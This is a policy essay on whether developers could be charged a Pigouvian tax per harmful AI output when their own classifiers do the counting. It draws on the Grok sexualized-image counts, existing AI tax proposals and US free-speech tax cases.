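# Taxing Harmful AI Outputs When the Developer's Own Classifiers Do the Counting

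## What a charge on harmful AI outputs is and what it needs

A Pigouvian levy is a charge on an activity that harms other people, set equal to the damage one more unit of the activity does to them. Under a carbon tax, the textbook example, a power station pays for each tonne it emits, so it has a reason to emit less. A similar levy on artificial intelligence (AI) could charge the developer, the company that builds and runs the model, a fixed sum for every harmful output. An output is anything the model returns to a user, such as a paragraph, a picture or a piece of code.

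A tax on harmful outputs needs a count of them, and the developer is best placed to see them all. A large model produces too many outputs for people to read, so classifiers would have to do the counting. These are programs that score each output for signs of a given kind of harm. The developer builds, tunes and runs the classifiers, so its tax would be based on a count produced by its own software.

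### Pigou's rule

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on someone who didn't agree to it and isn't compensated. Suppose a user has a model write a convincing fake message from a bank, and a stranger who receives it loses $500. The developer keeps the user's subscription fee and neither of them bears the loss, so neither has a financial reason to prevent it. As a result, there are more such messages than there would be if the people responsible had to cover the losses.

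The English economist Arthur Pigou set out the problem and a remedy in *The Economics of Welfare*. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, date the argument to 1920 and note that Pigou, whose examples included industrial smoke, did not use the word "externality". The remedy is a tax that raises the producer's private cost to the full cost to society. The tax should therefore equal the marginal damage, which is the harm to others, in money, from one more unit. For each unit, the producer then prevents the harm if that costs less than the tax, and otherwise pays a tax that matches the damage.

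Under this arrangement, the government does not have to know how a producer reduces its harm or what that costs. Avi-Yonah (2025), in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, gives this as a reason to prefer taxes to direct rules, because private firms usually know more than the legislature and can respond better. A levy also differs from damages in court because it needs no plaintiff. Lawsuits over defamatory or infringing outputs go case by case, as Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, and few of the people whom a model defames can afford to sue.

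Tax lawyers and economists distinguish four parts of a tax. The base is the quantity taxed, such as kilowatt-hours or profits. The rate is the amount due per unit of the base. The taxpayer is whoever the law makes liable. The incidence describes who bears the cost once prices and wages have adjusted, which may be someone other than the taxpayer, since a firm can raise its prices. In a levy on harmful outputs, the base is a number of outputs (the harm base), the rate is an amount per output, and the taxpayer is the developer. The developer's customers will probably bear some of the cost.

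That last point is less damaging than it may sound. Faivre and Cen observe that corrective taxes often work by raising prices, which reduces sales. With AI outputs, this effect is poorly targeted, because a developer that raises its general price charges honest users and scammers alike. The essential requirement is that each harmful output the developer prevents still takes one unit of the charge off its bill, whoever ends up paying.

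### An invented developer

A hypothetical company's model produces 1 billion outputs a month. With no levy, 2 million of them are harmful, and each of those does $1 of damage to somebody else. Prevalence, the share of all outputs that are in fact harmful, is therefore 0.2%.

The developer can prevent harmful outputs by training the model differently or having it refuse more requests, and it uses the cheapest measures first. If *H* is the number of harmful outputs that remain, in millions, preventing one more costs 2 − *H* dollars. *H* starts at 2, so preventing the first output costs almost nothing. When 1 million remain, preventing the next costs $1, and preventing the last would cost $2.

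Now the government charges $1 per harmful output. The developer prevents outputs as long as preventing one more costs less than $1, so it stops where 2 − *H* = 1. That leaves 1 million harmful outputs a month, a prevalence of 0.1%. Preventing the other million avoids $1 million of damage. The cost of preventing each additional output rises steadily from zero to $1, so the average is 50 cents and the total is $0.5 million. Society is better off by the difference, $0.5 million a month.

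| | Harmful outputs left | Damage to others | Cost of prevention | Damage plus prevention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No levy | 2 million | $2 million | $0 | $2 million |
| $1 per harmful output | 1 million | $1 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| No harmful outputs at all | 0 | $0 | $2 million | $2 million |

The developer also pays $1 million in tax on the outputs that remain. The tax is an expense for the developer, but it is not in the table because it transfers money to the government without using up any resources. Tax and prevention together come to $1.5 million a month, or 0.15 cents for each of the developer's billion outputs. Customers would see prices rise by roughly that amount if the developer passed on the full expense.

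As the bottom row of the table shows, stopping every harmful output would cost $2 million and avoid $2 million of damage, so in this example it is worth no more than doing nothing. Preventing the second million outputs costs $1.5 million and avoids only $1 million of harm. Faivre and Cen record the common complaint that a company may treat a corrective tax as a fee and carry on. The hypothetical developer does this with 1 million outputs a month, and under Pigou's rule it should. Anyone who finds this intolerable for a particular kind of output has a reason to want that kind prohibited, and a better-chosen tax rate will not satisfy them.

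### What has to hold for the rule to work

The example worked because it assumed that there was a unit to count, that each unit caused a known amount of damage, and that the developer could lower the count only by doing less harm.

Counting is easy for some taxes, since utilities already record how much electricity and water a data center uses. Governments that want to tax AI more directly have struggled to define even units that involve no judgment about harm. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, asked, "What counts as one robot?" and raised the same doubt about the token, the small chunk of text in which language models read and write. Harmful outputs are harder to count than robots or tokens because somebody must first draw the line between harmful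 and harmless, and then a person or a machine has to place each of a billion outputs on one side of it.

Even a perfect count would leave the damage per unit unknown. Faivre and Cen use water as an example. A gallon drawn in a dry region does more harm than one drawn where water is plentiful, so a uniform charge per gallon is wrong in both places. The harm from AI outputs also varies, since the same scam message can go to one person's spam folder and empty another person's bank account. Faivre and Cen describe the harm from misinformation as diffuse and hard to attribute to specific outputs. A levy can still work if the average is about right and the developer cannot tell the less harmful cases from the more harmful ones, but someone has to estimate that average. The invented developer's $1 is an assumption, and no real category of output comes with such a figure.

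The remaining condition, that the count can fall only if harm falls, is the hardest to meet when developers run their own classifiers. A carbon tax on fuel meets it fairly well, because fuel is bulky and is recorded by buyers and sellers who have no interest in each other's tax bills. Sponsors of AI taxes already worry about this condition for much simpler tax bases. Representative Greg Casar's bill to tax AI tokens would measure sales by revenue as well as by tokens, so that companies cannot escape the tax by changing a definition, according to the interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*.

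Suppose the condition fails because the invented developer finds a way to hide a harmful output from the count for 10 cents, and nobody notices. It now prevents harm only while prevention costs less than 10 cents an output, so it stops after the first 100,000. It spends $5,000 on those and $190,000 on hiding the other 1.9 million. It declares a count of zero and owes no tax. Its total outlay falls from $1.5 million to $195,000 a month, while the damage to others is $1.9 million, almost as much as with no levy. This happens even though the rate is right. Under a charge per counted output, the developer gains most by lowering the count in the cheapest way, so the rule delivers its benefit only where the cheapest way is to prevent harm.

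### The classifier as a meter

A classifier gives each output a score, say between 0 and 1, with higher scores for outputs that look more like the harmful examples it learned from. The developer picks a threshold, and the classifier flags outputs that score above it. With a threshold of 0.9, it flags little besides blatant cases. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches many more harmful outputs but also flags a good deal of innocent material, such as an answer to a nurse's question about overdoses or a novelist's murder scene.

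Two numbers describe how well a classifier performs at a given threshold: sensitivity, the share of harmful outputs it flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless outputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so adjusting it improves one number but worsens the other. The developer needs a better classifier to improve both.

The invented developer's classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With the $1 levy in force, the month's billion outputs include 1 million harmful ones, of which the classifier flags 900,000 and misses 100,000. It also flags 999,000 of the 999 million harmless outputs. A little over half of its 1,899,000 flags are therefore mistakes.

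Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are in fact harmful, is about 47% here. It depends on both the classifier and how common the harm is. Before the levy, when 2 million outputs were harmful, the same classifier at the same threshold had a precision of about 64%. When a developer reduces its model's harmful outputs, the classifier makes fewer correct flags but almost as many false alarms, so its precision falls.

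A tax of $1 per flag would charge the developer $1.9 million for $1 million of damage. An official who knew both error rates could use the flags to estimate the true number of harmful outputs, but those rates hold only at one threshold. Unlike an electricity customer, who can't adjust the meter, the developer can change that threshold in an afternoon.

### What others have proposed to tax

Many AI taxes were proposed in 2026, most of them on things that are easier to count than harm. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would levy a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies. Virginia's lawmakers approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes Casar's tax as narrower than Sanders's, with specific uses for the money. Gordon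 and Patel report in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that Senator Ron Wyden proposed an excise tax to help the communities and workers most affected by data center construction. Gordon and Patel also complain that the debate turned to which tax to adopt before lawmakers had said what they were trying to achieve.

The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, an American research group, lists three broad aims that Congress could use its taxing power to pursue: addressing the specific harms of AI, fairer distribution, and public ownership. But even proposals described as Pigouvian tend to put the charge on inputs. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) has a section on Pigouvian taxes, and its examples for AI are taxes on data centers' electricity, on carbon emissions, and on the number of computing operations each company performs. The first two are tied to a harm, the pollution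 from generating power. None of the three would charge a company more because its model writes scam messages instead of refusing to.

Two surveys of AI taxes came out in October 2026. Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur wrote *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026) for Brookings, and Ramzanali (2026) wrote *34 Ways to Tax AI* for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group. The Vanderbilt catalogue lists ten taxes on data centers, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, and four on automation, plus five general reforms such as a wealth tax. Its titles mention digital services, tokens, robotaxis and surveillance advertising, but none names a charge per harmful output.

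Faivre and Cen address the question more directly, going through AI's harms one by one and asking what kind of tax might suit each. They hold that a corrective tax should fall as close as possible to the harmful activity, on a quantity that officials can verify and the taxpayer can still reduce. Harmful outputs would seem to meet the first of these criteria better than any other tax base. For misinformation and the misuse of large models, though, Faivre and Cen turn to taxes on excess profits, which they concede do not price any particular harm at the margin. They also suggest tax relief for models that do well on safety benchmarks, but warn that firms might pass the tests while changing little about the underlying risk. They seem to choose these measures for ease of verification, since a tax office can check a profit figure with methods it already has.

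The campaign against "slop", the popular name for low-value AI content made in bulk, also retreats from judging outputs. In *The Slop Tax, a Brief Introduction*, the technologist Mike Pepi proposes that AI companies pay about 1% of their market capitalization each year into a cultural trust. A firm would owe the same amount whatever the quality of its model's output. RightsTech's *Taxing the Slop* would instead charge by the volume of output. It argues that a tax on bad content runs into content moderation's old dispute over what counts as bad and who decides, and that a tax on all content avoids this dispute.

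A flat charge on every output does avoid this problem, but it gives the developer no incentive to make outputs safer. Before any levy, the invented developer's billion outputs cause $2 million in damage, an average of 0.2 cents each. A charge of 0.2 cents per output would collect the full $2 million, but the developer would save nothing by turning a harmful output into a harmless one. It could only lower its bill by producing less. That may be acceptable for slop, if one agrees with RightsTech that the quantity is itself the harm, but for fraud or instructions for violence it defeats most of the tax's purpose.

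Some proposals inspired by social media do target harmful content. *Misinformation as Information Pollution* (2023) argues for a Pigouvian tax on misinformation on platforms, and cites the influx of misleading AI-generated material as a reason to expect the problem to grow. In *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, Zhang and Zhang (2025) model an economy in which AI makes low-quality content cheap to produce while good content stays costly, and use the model to derive an index of information pollution. The index measures the health of a whole information ecosystem, but a tax office would need to know a company's share of the pollution to bill it.

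In *'Polluter Pays'*, Popa-Wyatt and Deshmukh come closer to a workable method of measurement. They would tax platforms such as X, Instagram and Facebook for how their algorithms amplify harmful content. Auditors with privileged access to a company's internal data would calculate its "harmful content exposure rate", which would determine its tax rate. To define harmful content, they suggest categories that Britain's Online Safety Act and its regulator, Ofcom, already use, such as intimate images shared without consent. They prefer this tax to fines, which come after the harm and which a large company can absorb, and to age bans, which many children get around.

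The proposal covers amplification rather than what AI models write, but it is relevant here because of who does the counting. Popa-Wyatt and Deshmukh model the arrangement on financial audits, so an accredited outsider computes the taxable figure, though from records that the company keeps. They do not say how the auditors would sort harmful posts from harmless ones on a large platform, and it is hard to imagine them doing it without a classifier, quite possibly the platform's own. If the exposure rate means harmful views as a share of all views, a platform could also lower it by showing people more harmless material, without reducing the number of harmful views. The invented developer could do the same. If it doubled its outputs to 2 billion a month and the number of harmful ones stayed at 1 million, its rate would halve to 0.05% but the damage would still be $1 million.

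None of these proposals would charge a developer a set sum for each harmful output of its model. The closest is a law review proposal by Avi-Yonah and colleagues at the University of Michigan. They would treat an AI program as a legal person, separate from the corporation that owns it, and tax its income at a rate that rises with its score on an index of harm. For defamation, the score could be the percentage of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. The owner would measure the score first, and the US Internal Revenue Service would audit the measurement.

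This tax is not a Pigouvian levy, however, because it is charged on income and harm only changes the rate. Suppose the rate rises by one percentage point for every 100,000 harmful outputs. A program that earns $50 million a month then pays an extra $500,000 for those outputs, or $5 each, while a program that earns $5 million pays 50 cents each. If each output does $1 of damage, the first program's charge is five times too high and the second's is half what it should be. Avi-Yonah also says that the ideal regulatory tax raises no revenue, since it would eliminate the behavior it targets. Pigou's rule does not require eliminating the behavior, and the hypothetical developer's levy raises $1 million a month when it works as intended.

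Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax. If a tax on AI programs defined income the way the corporate tax does, a program running at a loss would owe nothing, no matter how often it defamed people. A charge per harmful output would be due regardless of profit, but it would require someone who could be trusted to count the outputs.

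## Deciding which harmful outputs can be charged for

Harmful outputs vary widely, so a legislature that wanted a levy would first have to list the kinds it meant to charge for. Six obvious candidates are sexual images of real people made without their consent, child abuse images, material for fraud, false information, instructions for attacks, and replies that endanger users in crisis. A kind of output suits a per-unit charge if the damage is attributable to individual outputs, people can agree on what counts as one, and neither the law nor ordinary moral judgment rules out putting a price on it.

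### Whether the damage belongs to one output

A single tax rate suits carbon dioxide because every tonne mixes into the same atmosphere and does the same damage, whoever emits it. But the damage from an AI output depends on what somebody does with it, so two identical fake bank messages can cause very different amounts of harm.

This kind of variation does not by itself make a levy ineffective. Suppose the invented developer's 2 million harmful outputs are all fake bank messages. One in a hundred costs somebody $100 and the rest do no damage, so the average damage is still $1. Under a $1 charge, the developer prevents the million messages that are cheapest to prevent. If damaging messages are as common in that million as in the other, it prevents 10,000 of the 20,000 and avoids $1 million of damage, the same amount as if every message did $1 of damage.

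The damaging messages may not be spread evenly between outputs that are cheap to prevent and outputs that are expensive to prevent. The cheapest requests to refuse probably come from clumsy users who say they want to rob someone. A practiced criminal might ask for a "sample security notice" instead, which costs more to catch. If all 20,000 damaging messages are among the million that are expensive to prevent, the developer spends $0.5 million on prevention and pays $1 million in tax, and strangers lose the same $2 million as before. So a levy needs an estimate of the average harm per output, which is already hard to get, and it also needs that average to be roughly the same for both groups.

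Sexual images of real people come closer to the carbon case, at least when the system posts them in public. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network X. They point out that making such an image used to take four steps: finding a tool, getting a photograph, generating the picture in private, and distributing it somewhere else. On X, a user replies to a photograph with a request and Grok publishes the result in the same thread, so the user makes no further decision before the image does harm. About 86% of the abusive conversations they found targeted a single person, so most of these outputs have one identifiable victim. The damage still varies with who sees the picture, and an image that never leaves the user's phone presumably does less.

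The same reasoning applies to child abuse images. False information is harder to charge for because it is diffuse, and Faivre and Cen give another reason. Users have to correct decisions they based on false outputs, and they also spend time checking outputs before relying on them. They have to check true outputs too, because they don't know in advance which ones are false. The time spent checking is a harm caused by the model's general unreliability, so it can't be attributed to any single output.

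A false statement about a named person or company is different, because its victim can point to it. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) recounts how a Munich court provisionally ordered Google in May 2026 to stop showing an AI-written search summary that falsely accused two publishers of running scams. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes a libel suit against Google by the activist Robby Starbuck over statements from its AI tools. Even so, a false accusation does little damage to a person's reputation if only that person sees it.

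Replies to users in crisis fail this test most clearly. Stanger and Schneier describe a fourteen-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot from the AI companion company Character.AI. If the conversation contributed to his death, it is hard to say which of the chatbot's replies should be charged for. Many might have been harmless, or even kind, in a different conversation. A legislature could charge for the whole conversation instead, but then the developer would owe the same amount for one harmful exchange as for six months of them.

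Instructions for attacks have the opposite problem, since nearly all the damage comes from very few outputs. A widow is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting that killed her husband at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Most people who ask a chatbot about guns or building layouts never hurt anyone. In principle, a levy could charge for expected damage. A one-in-ten-million chance of a $1 billion disaster would justify a $100 charge. But if the true chance is one in a hundred million, the right charge is $10, and no record of past attacks would be long enough to distinguish the two. Faivre and Cen similarly argue that it is hard to forecast who will misuse which capabilities for cyberattacks.

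### Three counts of the same chatbot's pictures

Even when each output does its own damage, a tax needs a definition that two honest people would apply in the same way. An unusual test of this came around New Year 2026, when users flooded X with requests for Grok to undress people in photographs. Because the resulting pictures were public, three outside groups were able to count them without the company's help.

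In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted sexualized images of women for the New York Times. They used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of Grok's images and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then reviewed a selection by hand. Their article links to an open-source object detector and to OpenAI's moderation tool, so they probably used a rival developer's classifier for part of the count.

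The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, used an AI tool to label a random sample of 20,000 Grok images. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualized and from that estimated a total of 3,002,712, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH counted photorealistic pictures of anyone in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids.

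In *Grok Unleashed*, written for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) used Google's Gemini model to label another 20,000 images and confirmed the proportions by hand on 100 of them. Bouchaud counted people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, and did not estimate a total for all of X.

| Count | What it counted | Period | Method | Share | What a $1 charge would have raised |
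| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conger and colleagues, New York Times | Sexualized images of women | December 31 to January 8 | Two AI models on 525,000 images, with some checked by hand | 41% of 4.4 million | $1.8 million |
| CCDH | Sexualized images of men, women or children, including anyone in swimwear | December 29 to January 8 or 9 (reports differ) | AI tool on a random 20,000 | 65% of 4.6 million | $3.0 million |
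| Bouchaud, AI Forensics | People in minimal attire | December 25 to January 1 | Gemini on 20,000 images, with 100 checked by hand | 53% of the sample | $10,600 on the sample, or $2.4 million if the share held for 4.6 million images |

The different dates explain little of the gap between the first two bills. If Conger and colleagues' 41% applied to the CCDH's 4.6 million images, the charge would raise $1.9 million, still $1.1 million short of the CCDH's figure. The rest comes from the definitions and from how the AI tools applied them. Part of it may be that one count left out men. Bouchaud found that 81% of the people in minimal attire presented as women, so women in minimal attire made up about 43% of that sample, close to the newspaper's 41%. Whether the statute says "women" or "people" could change the charge by hundreds of thousands of dollars over nine days.

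The count also depends on which clothing the definition covers. After X tightened its rules in mid-January, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly stopped putting women in bikinis on request but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A one-piece counts as swimwear under the CCDH's definition but may not count as "minimal attire" under Bouchaud's. AI Forensics itself wants broader definitions than most laws use. Its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives the example of a picture altered to remove a Muslim woman's hijab, which no count of swimwear would include.

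None of the three counts established whether the people shown had consented, and lack of consent is what makes these images abusive. The CCDH did not consider what users had asked for, so it counted a swimsuit picture of an invented woman the same as one of a user's classmate. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-written summary, nevertheless called all 3 million images non-consensual. A tax office that relied on this entry would have charged for pictures of invented people.

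Attempts to count only non-consensual images have produced far smaller numbers than the CCDH's estimate, which works out at 190 sexualized images a minute. Copyleaks, which detects AI content, found roughly one non-consensual image a minute among those it observed on December 31, Indicator reported. Copyleaks did not observe every image and called its figure conservative, so the ratio between the two figures is a poor measure of how many of the CCDH's images lacked consent.

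Fontana and colleagues made the most careful attempt, using public conversations from February 19 to March 27, 2026. They counted a case only if the user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied. Of 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image and the pictures were still available, an AI model flagged 2,643, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of those, or about 3% of the total. That is far below January's range of 41% to 65%, but the data cannot separate the effect of X's new restrictions from that of a much stricter definition. The model's and reviewer's counts are comparable because they cover the same conversations. A charge of $1 per case would have raised $2,643 on the model's count and $1,526 on the reviewer's.

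Three of the researchers also independently labeled a sample of 200 conversations. They were trained, followed the same written instructions and had no money at stake. Their labels agreed well by the standards of such work, but not completely. Sometimes they could not tell whether the picture showed a real person, or whether the person in the output was the one in the original photograph. They also disagreed about whether some images were intimate.

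They could not verify consent either. In 57 of the 1,526 cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and in the other 1,469 the user referred to somebody else. The wording is only a clue to consent, since a user can lie about being the subject, and someone can request a picture of a partner who has agreed to it. George Mason University's *Prevalence of Generative AI Sexualized Image Interactions by Adolescents*, a study of American teenagers, found that 55% had used "nudification" tools on themselves and 36% had been victims of images that others made without consent, though the two kinds of picture could look the same.

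A legislature could get around this by leaving consent out of the unit and charging for every sexual image made from a photograph of a real person, unless the developer had that person's recorded permission. A classifier can compare an input photograph with an output. The developer would have to prove consent, and it can build a way of collecting it. Under this definition, developers would pay for some harmless pictures that couples make of each other, but not for pictures of celebrities made from a name alone. Still, two inspectors would probably agree far more often about this unit than about a "non-consensual" one.

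For images of children, the test is age rather than consent, and software has to guess age from a face. The CCDH found 101 sexualized images of likely children in its sample of 20,000. Bouchaud manually reviewed the images of people who appeared to be 18 or younger and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire. Applied to 4.6 million images, the two rates give about 23,000 and 6,900. The samples come from different weeks, so disagreement about what to count doesn't explain the whole gap. There is little dispute about the most extreme images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) describes topless pictures of young girls that dark web users said they had made with Grok.

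The other candidates have no comparable public counts, but their difficulties are easy to predict. A fake bank message looks the same whether a thief or a company's security trainer asked for it. Working code that exploits a software flaw can be used to attack a system or to test its security. People who agree on what counts as a scam may disagree bitterly about whether a claim about vaccines or an election is false. To judge a reply to a user in crisis, a reviewer would need to know how that user was feeling, which may not be clear even from the full conversation.

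### Taxes on speech

In the United States, a tax that depends on the content of a text or picture is subject to the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech or of the press. In the 1930s, Louisiana imposed a 2% tax on advertising receipts at newspapers with a weekly circulation above 20,000, nearly all of which opposed Senator Huey Long. Long and the governor told legislators that it was "a tax on lying", at two cents a lie. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1936.

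The Court retold that episode in *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), which concerned a tax with no sign of a hostile motive. Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that publications used and exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. Only 11 publishers owed anything in 1974, and the Minneapolis paper paid about two-thirds of the total. The Court objected that the state had singled out the press, and then a small group within it. The justices reasoned that a government that can choose whom to tax can use the tax to threaten them, without having to answer to all its voters as it would for a general tax. Minnesota's need for revenue did not justify the tax, because the state could have taxed businesses generally.

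Four years later, Arkansas lost a case that bears even more directly on harmful outputs. The state's sales tax exempted newspapers and religious, professional, trade and sports journals, but *Arkansas Times*, a general-interest monthly, had to pay. Officials had to look at what a magazine was about to decide whether it was exempt. In *Arkansas Writers' Project, Inc. v. Ragland* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court called such scrutiny "entirely incompatible with the First Amendment's guarantee of freedom of the press". A state could defend such a tax only by showing that it was necessary to serve a compelling interest and narrowly drawn to achieve it.

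In *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Arkansas to apply its general sales tax to cable television even though the state taxed other media differently. According to FIRE, a free-speech organization, a tax is suspect if it threatens to suppress particular ideas, targets a small group of speakers, or depends on the content of their speech. A levy on harmful outputs would depend on content by design and would fall on a handful of developers. RightsTech favors a flat charge on every output, which would be much safer in court, though it may have other faults.

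A levy could still be constitutional if it covered only material the First Amendment doesn't protect, such as fraud, defamation and child sexual abuse material. The counting method would then raise a constitutional problem too, because a charge per flag would tax the invented developer's 999,000 false alarms a month, many of them lawful speech. A judge could hardly call such a tax narrowly drawn. Using a company's software instead of an official to read the outputs might not resolve the objection in the Arkansas case, since the state would still set the tax by content, and auditors would presumably read some private outputs to check the results.

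All this assumes that AI output is speech, and the courts have not settled whether it is. Character.AI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit, arguing that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words, and in May 2025 the judge refused. OpenAI has raised the First Amendment as a defense in a suit over a sixteen-year-old's suicide. In Colorado, xAI has told a court that every choice in building Grok is an expressive act. Stanger and Schneier, who collected these examples, think the companies are inconsistent because they call the output protected speech when a state regulates it but attribute it to the machine when it hurts someone. In their view, words that no person chose are a product, and the company that built the model should be held responsible for them.

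*AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that letting a government decide which answers a model may give is clearly worse than treating them as speech. This concern applies even if machines have no rights, because readers have rights. A levy on "false" political answers would let officials make some answers more expensive than others. At a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took the middle position that some of what developers do is expressive and some is not. That position seems the most likely to prevail, and it would make a levy on narrow, plainly criminal uses much easier to defend than one on misinformation.

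The most relevant current dispute is over Minnesota's 2026 ban on technology that generates fake nude images of real people, which xAI challenged in court days before it took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI did not contest the state's interest in stopping the distribution of such images without consent, but argued that the law also covered many constitutionally protected pictures and exposed the company to a $500,000 penalty per violation. On July 31, a judge refused to halt the law (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge denies X.AI's attempt to stop Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). A federal appeals court then put it on hold (CBS News, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*).

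In September, the trial judge again declined to block Minnesota's nudification ban, finding that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). These rulings decided only whether the law could operate while the case continued, but they suggest that judges will treat preventing sexual images of real people as a serious state interest, which is one of the two things a state would have to show to defend a content-based tax.

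Human rights law in Europe allows limits on expression that are lawful, necessary and proportionate, so a tax that depends on content would not face quite the American presumption against it. But existing European rules do not charge for outputs. AI Forensics wrote in January 2026 that the Digital Services Act requires large platforms such as X to assess and reduce risks from illegal content, while the AI Act treats models as products and does not govern what general-purpose models write or draw. A directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalize making sexual deepfakes without consent and then making them widely accessible. AI Forensics objected that the offense should not depend on wide distribution, and that victims still had no clear way to get a remedy. The later Munich order against Google does show one European court holding a company responsible for its model's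 words.

### Whether a price would permit the harm

If a developer must report illegal outputs, its tax return might also amount to a confession. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a man who took bets could invoke the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination when the government prosecuted him for failing to register for and pay a federal betting tax. A corporate developer could not use this defense, because the Court has held since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations lack this protection. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), it made even a company's sole shareholder hand over corporate records that might incriminate him. An engineer could still refuse to testify about their own part in a crime.

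The betting tax also shows that a government can tax something without permitting it. A bookmaker who paid the tax could still be prosecuted under gambling laws. A legislature could likewise ban a type of output and charge the developer for any that still occur. The developer would then have a reason to keep improving after it had done whatever the ban required.

In practice, the tax and the penalty would interfere with each other. MPR News (2026) reported that under Minnesota's law, companies could face a $500,000 penalty for each unlawful use, and the people depicted could sue for damages. A developer that declared one such image to pay a $1 tax would be giving the state evidence for a penalty 500,000 times as large, so it would do far better not to find the image. To get an honest count, the legislature would have to shield declared images from the penalty. A developer could then produce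 them for $1 each, and the levy would start to look like the permission its critics feared.

Something similar happened on X without a tax. As the outcry over Grok's pictures grew, X first responded by limiting image generation to paying subscribers. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all afterwards, and concluded that X had monetized the restriction instead of removing the capability. The heaviest users might not have minded a small charge. In Fontana and colleagues' data, nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, about 34 each. If the developer had passed on a $1 levy per case in full, each would have owed about $34 for the cases in that sample.

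A serious argument for charging even for harms that people disagree about is that the developer otherwise pays nothing for an output the law doesn't ban, and zero is the wrong price for anything that does some damage. According to Faivre and Cen, one advantage of taxes is that officials can put a price on a measurable activity without first settling contested definitions. A legislature might even adjust the rate to reflect the disagreement. If half of a panel of reviewers considered a picture harmful, the developer could owe 50 cents instead of a dollar, and would still have some reason to avoid making it.

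Officials can tax a data center's electricity use without settling what counts as AI, because a meter reading doesn't depend on the answer. A tax on harmful outputs is harder to apply because the count depends on a contested definition of harm. If the tax rate depended on a panel's votes, political speech would also be taxed more heavily the more reviewers disliked it, which is close to what the First Amendment is meant to prevent.

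The other reply is that some harms violate rights, and no one should be able to pay to violate a right. Faivre and Cen concede that a tax may be the wrong tool for such harms, and give discrimination and the loss of privacy as examples. Conger and colleagues quote a January 5 post by a woman who found a sexualized picture of herself on X: "I didn't give you my permission". Under a levy, the developer would weigh the cost of preventing such a picture against the charge. She would have no part in that decision, and the money would go to the treasury. With a lawsuit, she at least chooses whether to bring it and receives the damages if she wins.

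That reply is convincing against a levy that replaces a ban on sexual images of real people, but much less so where the harm is lost money. Most people who lose $500 to a scam would accept $500 and an apology as a fair remedy, and insurers routinely price such losses.

### What is left to charge for

| Output | Does the damage belong to one output? | Can people agree on the unit? | Do law and principle allow a price? |
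| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual images of real people without consent | Mostly, once public | Only if the definition leaves out consent | Doubtful: a price conflicts with bans and with the right of the person shown |
| Child abuse images | Yes | Mostly, though software must guess ages | No: they are crimes that almost nobody would put a price on |
| Fraud material | On average | Yes, for a narrow class of messages | Probably |
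| False information in general | No | No | No in the US; doubtful elsewhere |
| False statements about a named person | Often, if others read them | Only after checking the facts | Possibly, though lawsuits fit better |
| Instructions for attacks | No: a few outputs do nearly all the damage | Partly, since the same text has honest uses | Doubtful |
| Replies that endanger users in crisis | No: the damage builds up over conversations | No | Doubtful |

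Only fraud material passes all three tests, and only in a narrow form. The definition would have to rely on features a reader can see, such as a message that pretends to come from a real bank, company or public office and asks for money or a password. Such a message is usually easy to prove false, because the user is not the organization it claims to come from. The sender commits the crime, so a developer that declares such a message admits that its safeguards failed, not that it committed fraud.

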